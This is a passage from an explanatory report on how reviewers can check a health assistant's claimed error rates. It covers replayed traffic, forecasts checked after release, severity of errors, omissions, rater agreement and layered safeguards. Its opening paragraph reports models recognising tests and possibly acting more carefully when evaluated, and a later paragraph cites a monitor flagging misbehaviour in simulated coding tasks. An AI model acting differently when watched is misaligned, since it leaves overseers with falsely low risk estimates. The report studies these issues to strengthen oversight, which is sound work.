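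If the service generated the answers by replaying old prompts, the reviewer should also check whether the model could tell it was being tested. If it could, it may have been more careful than usual, which would make the measured error rate too low. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic and far below the rate of at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations. The gap between replayed and real traffic was larger in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

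The last check comes after release. Before release, the service records its forecast, the grader, the measurement dates and the result that would count as failure. Williams and colleagues, for example, fixed a window from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. For the health service, the error rate on visible traffic in a random sample of January's prompts should be at most about 7.9%, which is the 5.9% plus the allowance for drift.

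This check is possible only if the service keeps its measuring tools unchanged. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed its simulation software too much since making them. The service should keep a working copy of the old grader and replay software until the forecast expires. The reviewer should also recompute the published rates from the raw counts. One of the two mistakes that Williams and colleagues corrected was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000, less than a third of the true figure.

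All of these checks start from the service's own claim, so they can miss a problem left out of that claim. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is unsafe, and that the regulator weigh it against the developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues also want challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. For the health assistant, such a challenger might point out that parents use it for their children even though its stated purpose is to answer adults' questions about their own health.

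### When a few errors cause most of the harm

An average error rate counts a wrong opening time and a wrong dose equally. At an error rate of 8.6%, the assistant gives 258 answers a day that contain a false claim. If one in 100 of those is dangerous, it gives two or three dangerous answers a day. A version with a lower error rate of 6% would give more dangerous answers, nine a day, if one in 20 of its errors were dangerous.

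*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that open-weight models with the same accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are, and that larger models tended to have a higher proportion of severe errors. It tested models with 3 to 37 billion active parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest systems. In OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra, the monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks for mild misbehaviour and 0.063% for serious misbehaviour, so an overall rate would almost entirely reflect the mild cases.

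A factual error rate also leaves out harmful omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested models on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most were failures to recommend something the patient needed. In *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an average harm score of 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for what it said. *First, do NOHARM* also calculated that recommending nothing would create a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A filter that deleted every answer would recommend nothing, and it would have a perfect score under conformal factuality.

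One good argument for keeping the average, though, is that people can measure it more reliably. A bound on severe errors is of little use if labellers can't agree on which errors are severe. Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), kappa was 0.856 for whether an answer was accurate and only 0.369 for how severe the harm was. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), which tested medical models in Hausa, found 0.70 for clinical correctness and 0.22 for harm.

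When a model makes fewer errors overall, it often makes fewer severe ones too. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), supplying clean evidence with the question raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The link is weaker for small changes. An agentic search system was slightly more accurate than a standard one (78.1% against 76.0%) but made slightly more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%), though differences this small could be due to chance.

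For some harms, the typical rate may matter most. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), welcomes OpenAI's move towards measuring real traffic, and doesn't much mind if a determined user can extract a hateful statement as long as such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable for insults, where each case does limited harm and the total depends on how many there are, but it's a poor argument for information about a fatal dose, where a single response could lead to a death.

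Low agreement on severity isn't enough reason to ignore it either, because better instructions can improve agreement. In nearly all of the Hausa study's 22 disagreements about harm, one rater counted an unintelligible reply to an emergency as harmful because the person got no help, and the other didn't because the reply contained no harmful advice. A written rule could have settled most of these disagreements.

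The health service should therefore keep the average as evidence that the assistant is usually right, and make a separate claim about dangerous answers. That claim needs a definition of a dangerous answer that covers missing warnings, and a much lower limit on how often such answers occur. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as aviation does.

Random sampling alone won't support such a limit, because very rare failures seldom appear in a sample. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found no critical errors in 1,008 evaluations, but a similar result for the assistant would not rule out about nine a day at its volume.

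Clymer and colleagues suggest instead designing the system so that several safeguards have to fail at once before anyone is harmed. The service could add a program that checks every dose against a medicines database. If the filter and the dose checker each miss 10% of dangerous doses, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same doses, 10% still get past. The service would have to run both safeguards on the same set of deliberately dangerous answers to find out which figure is closer to the truth.
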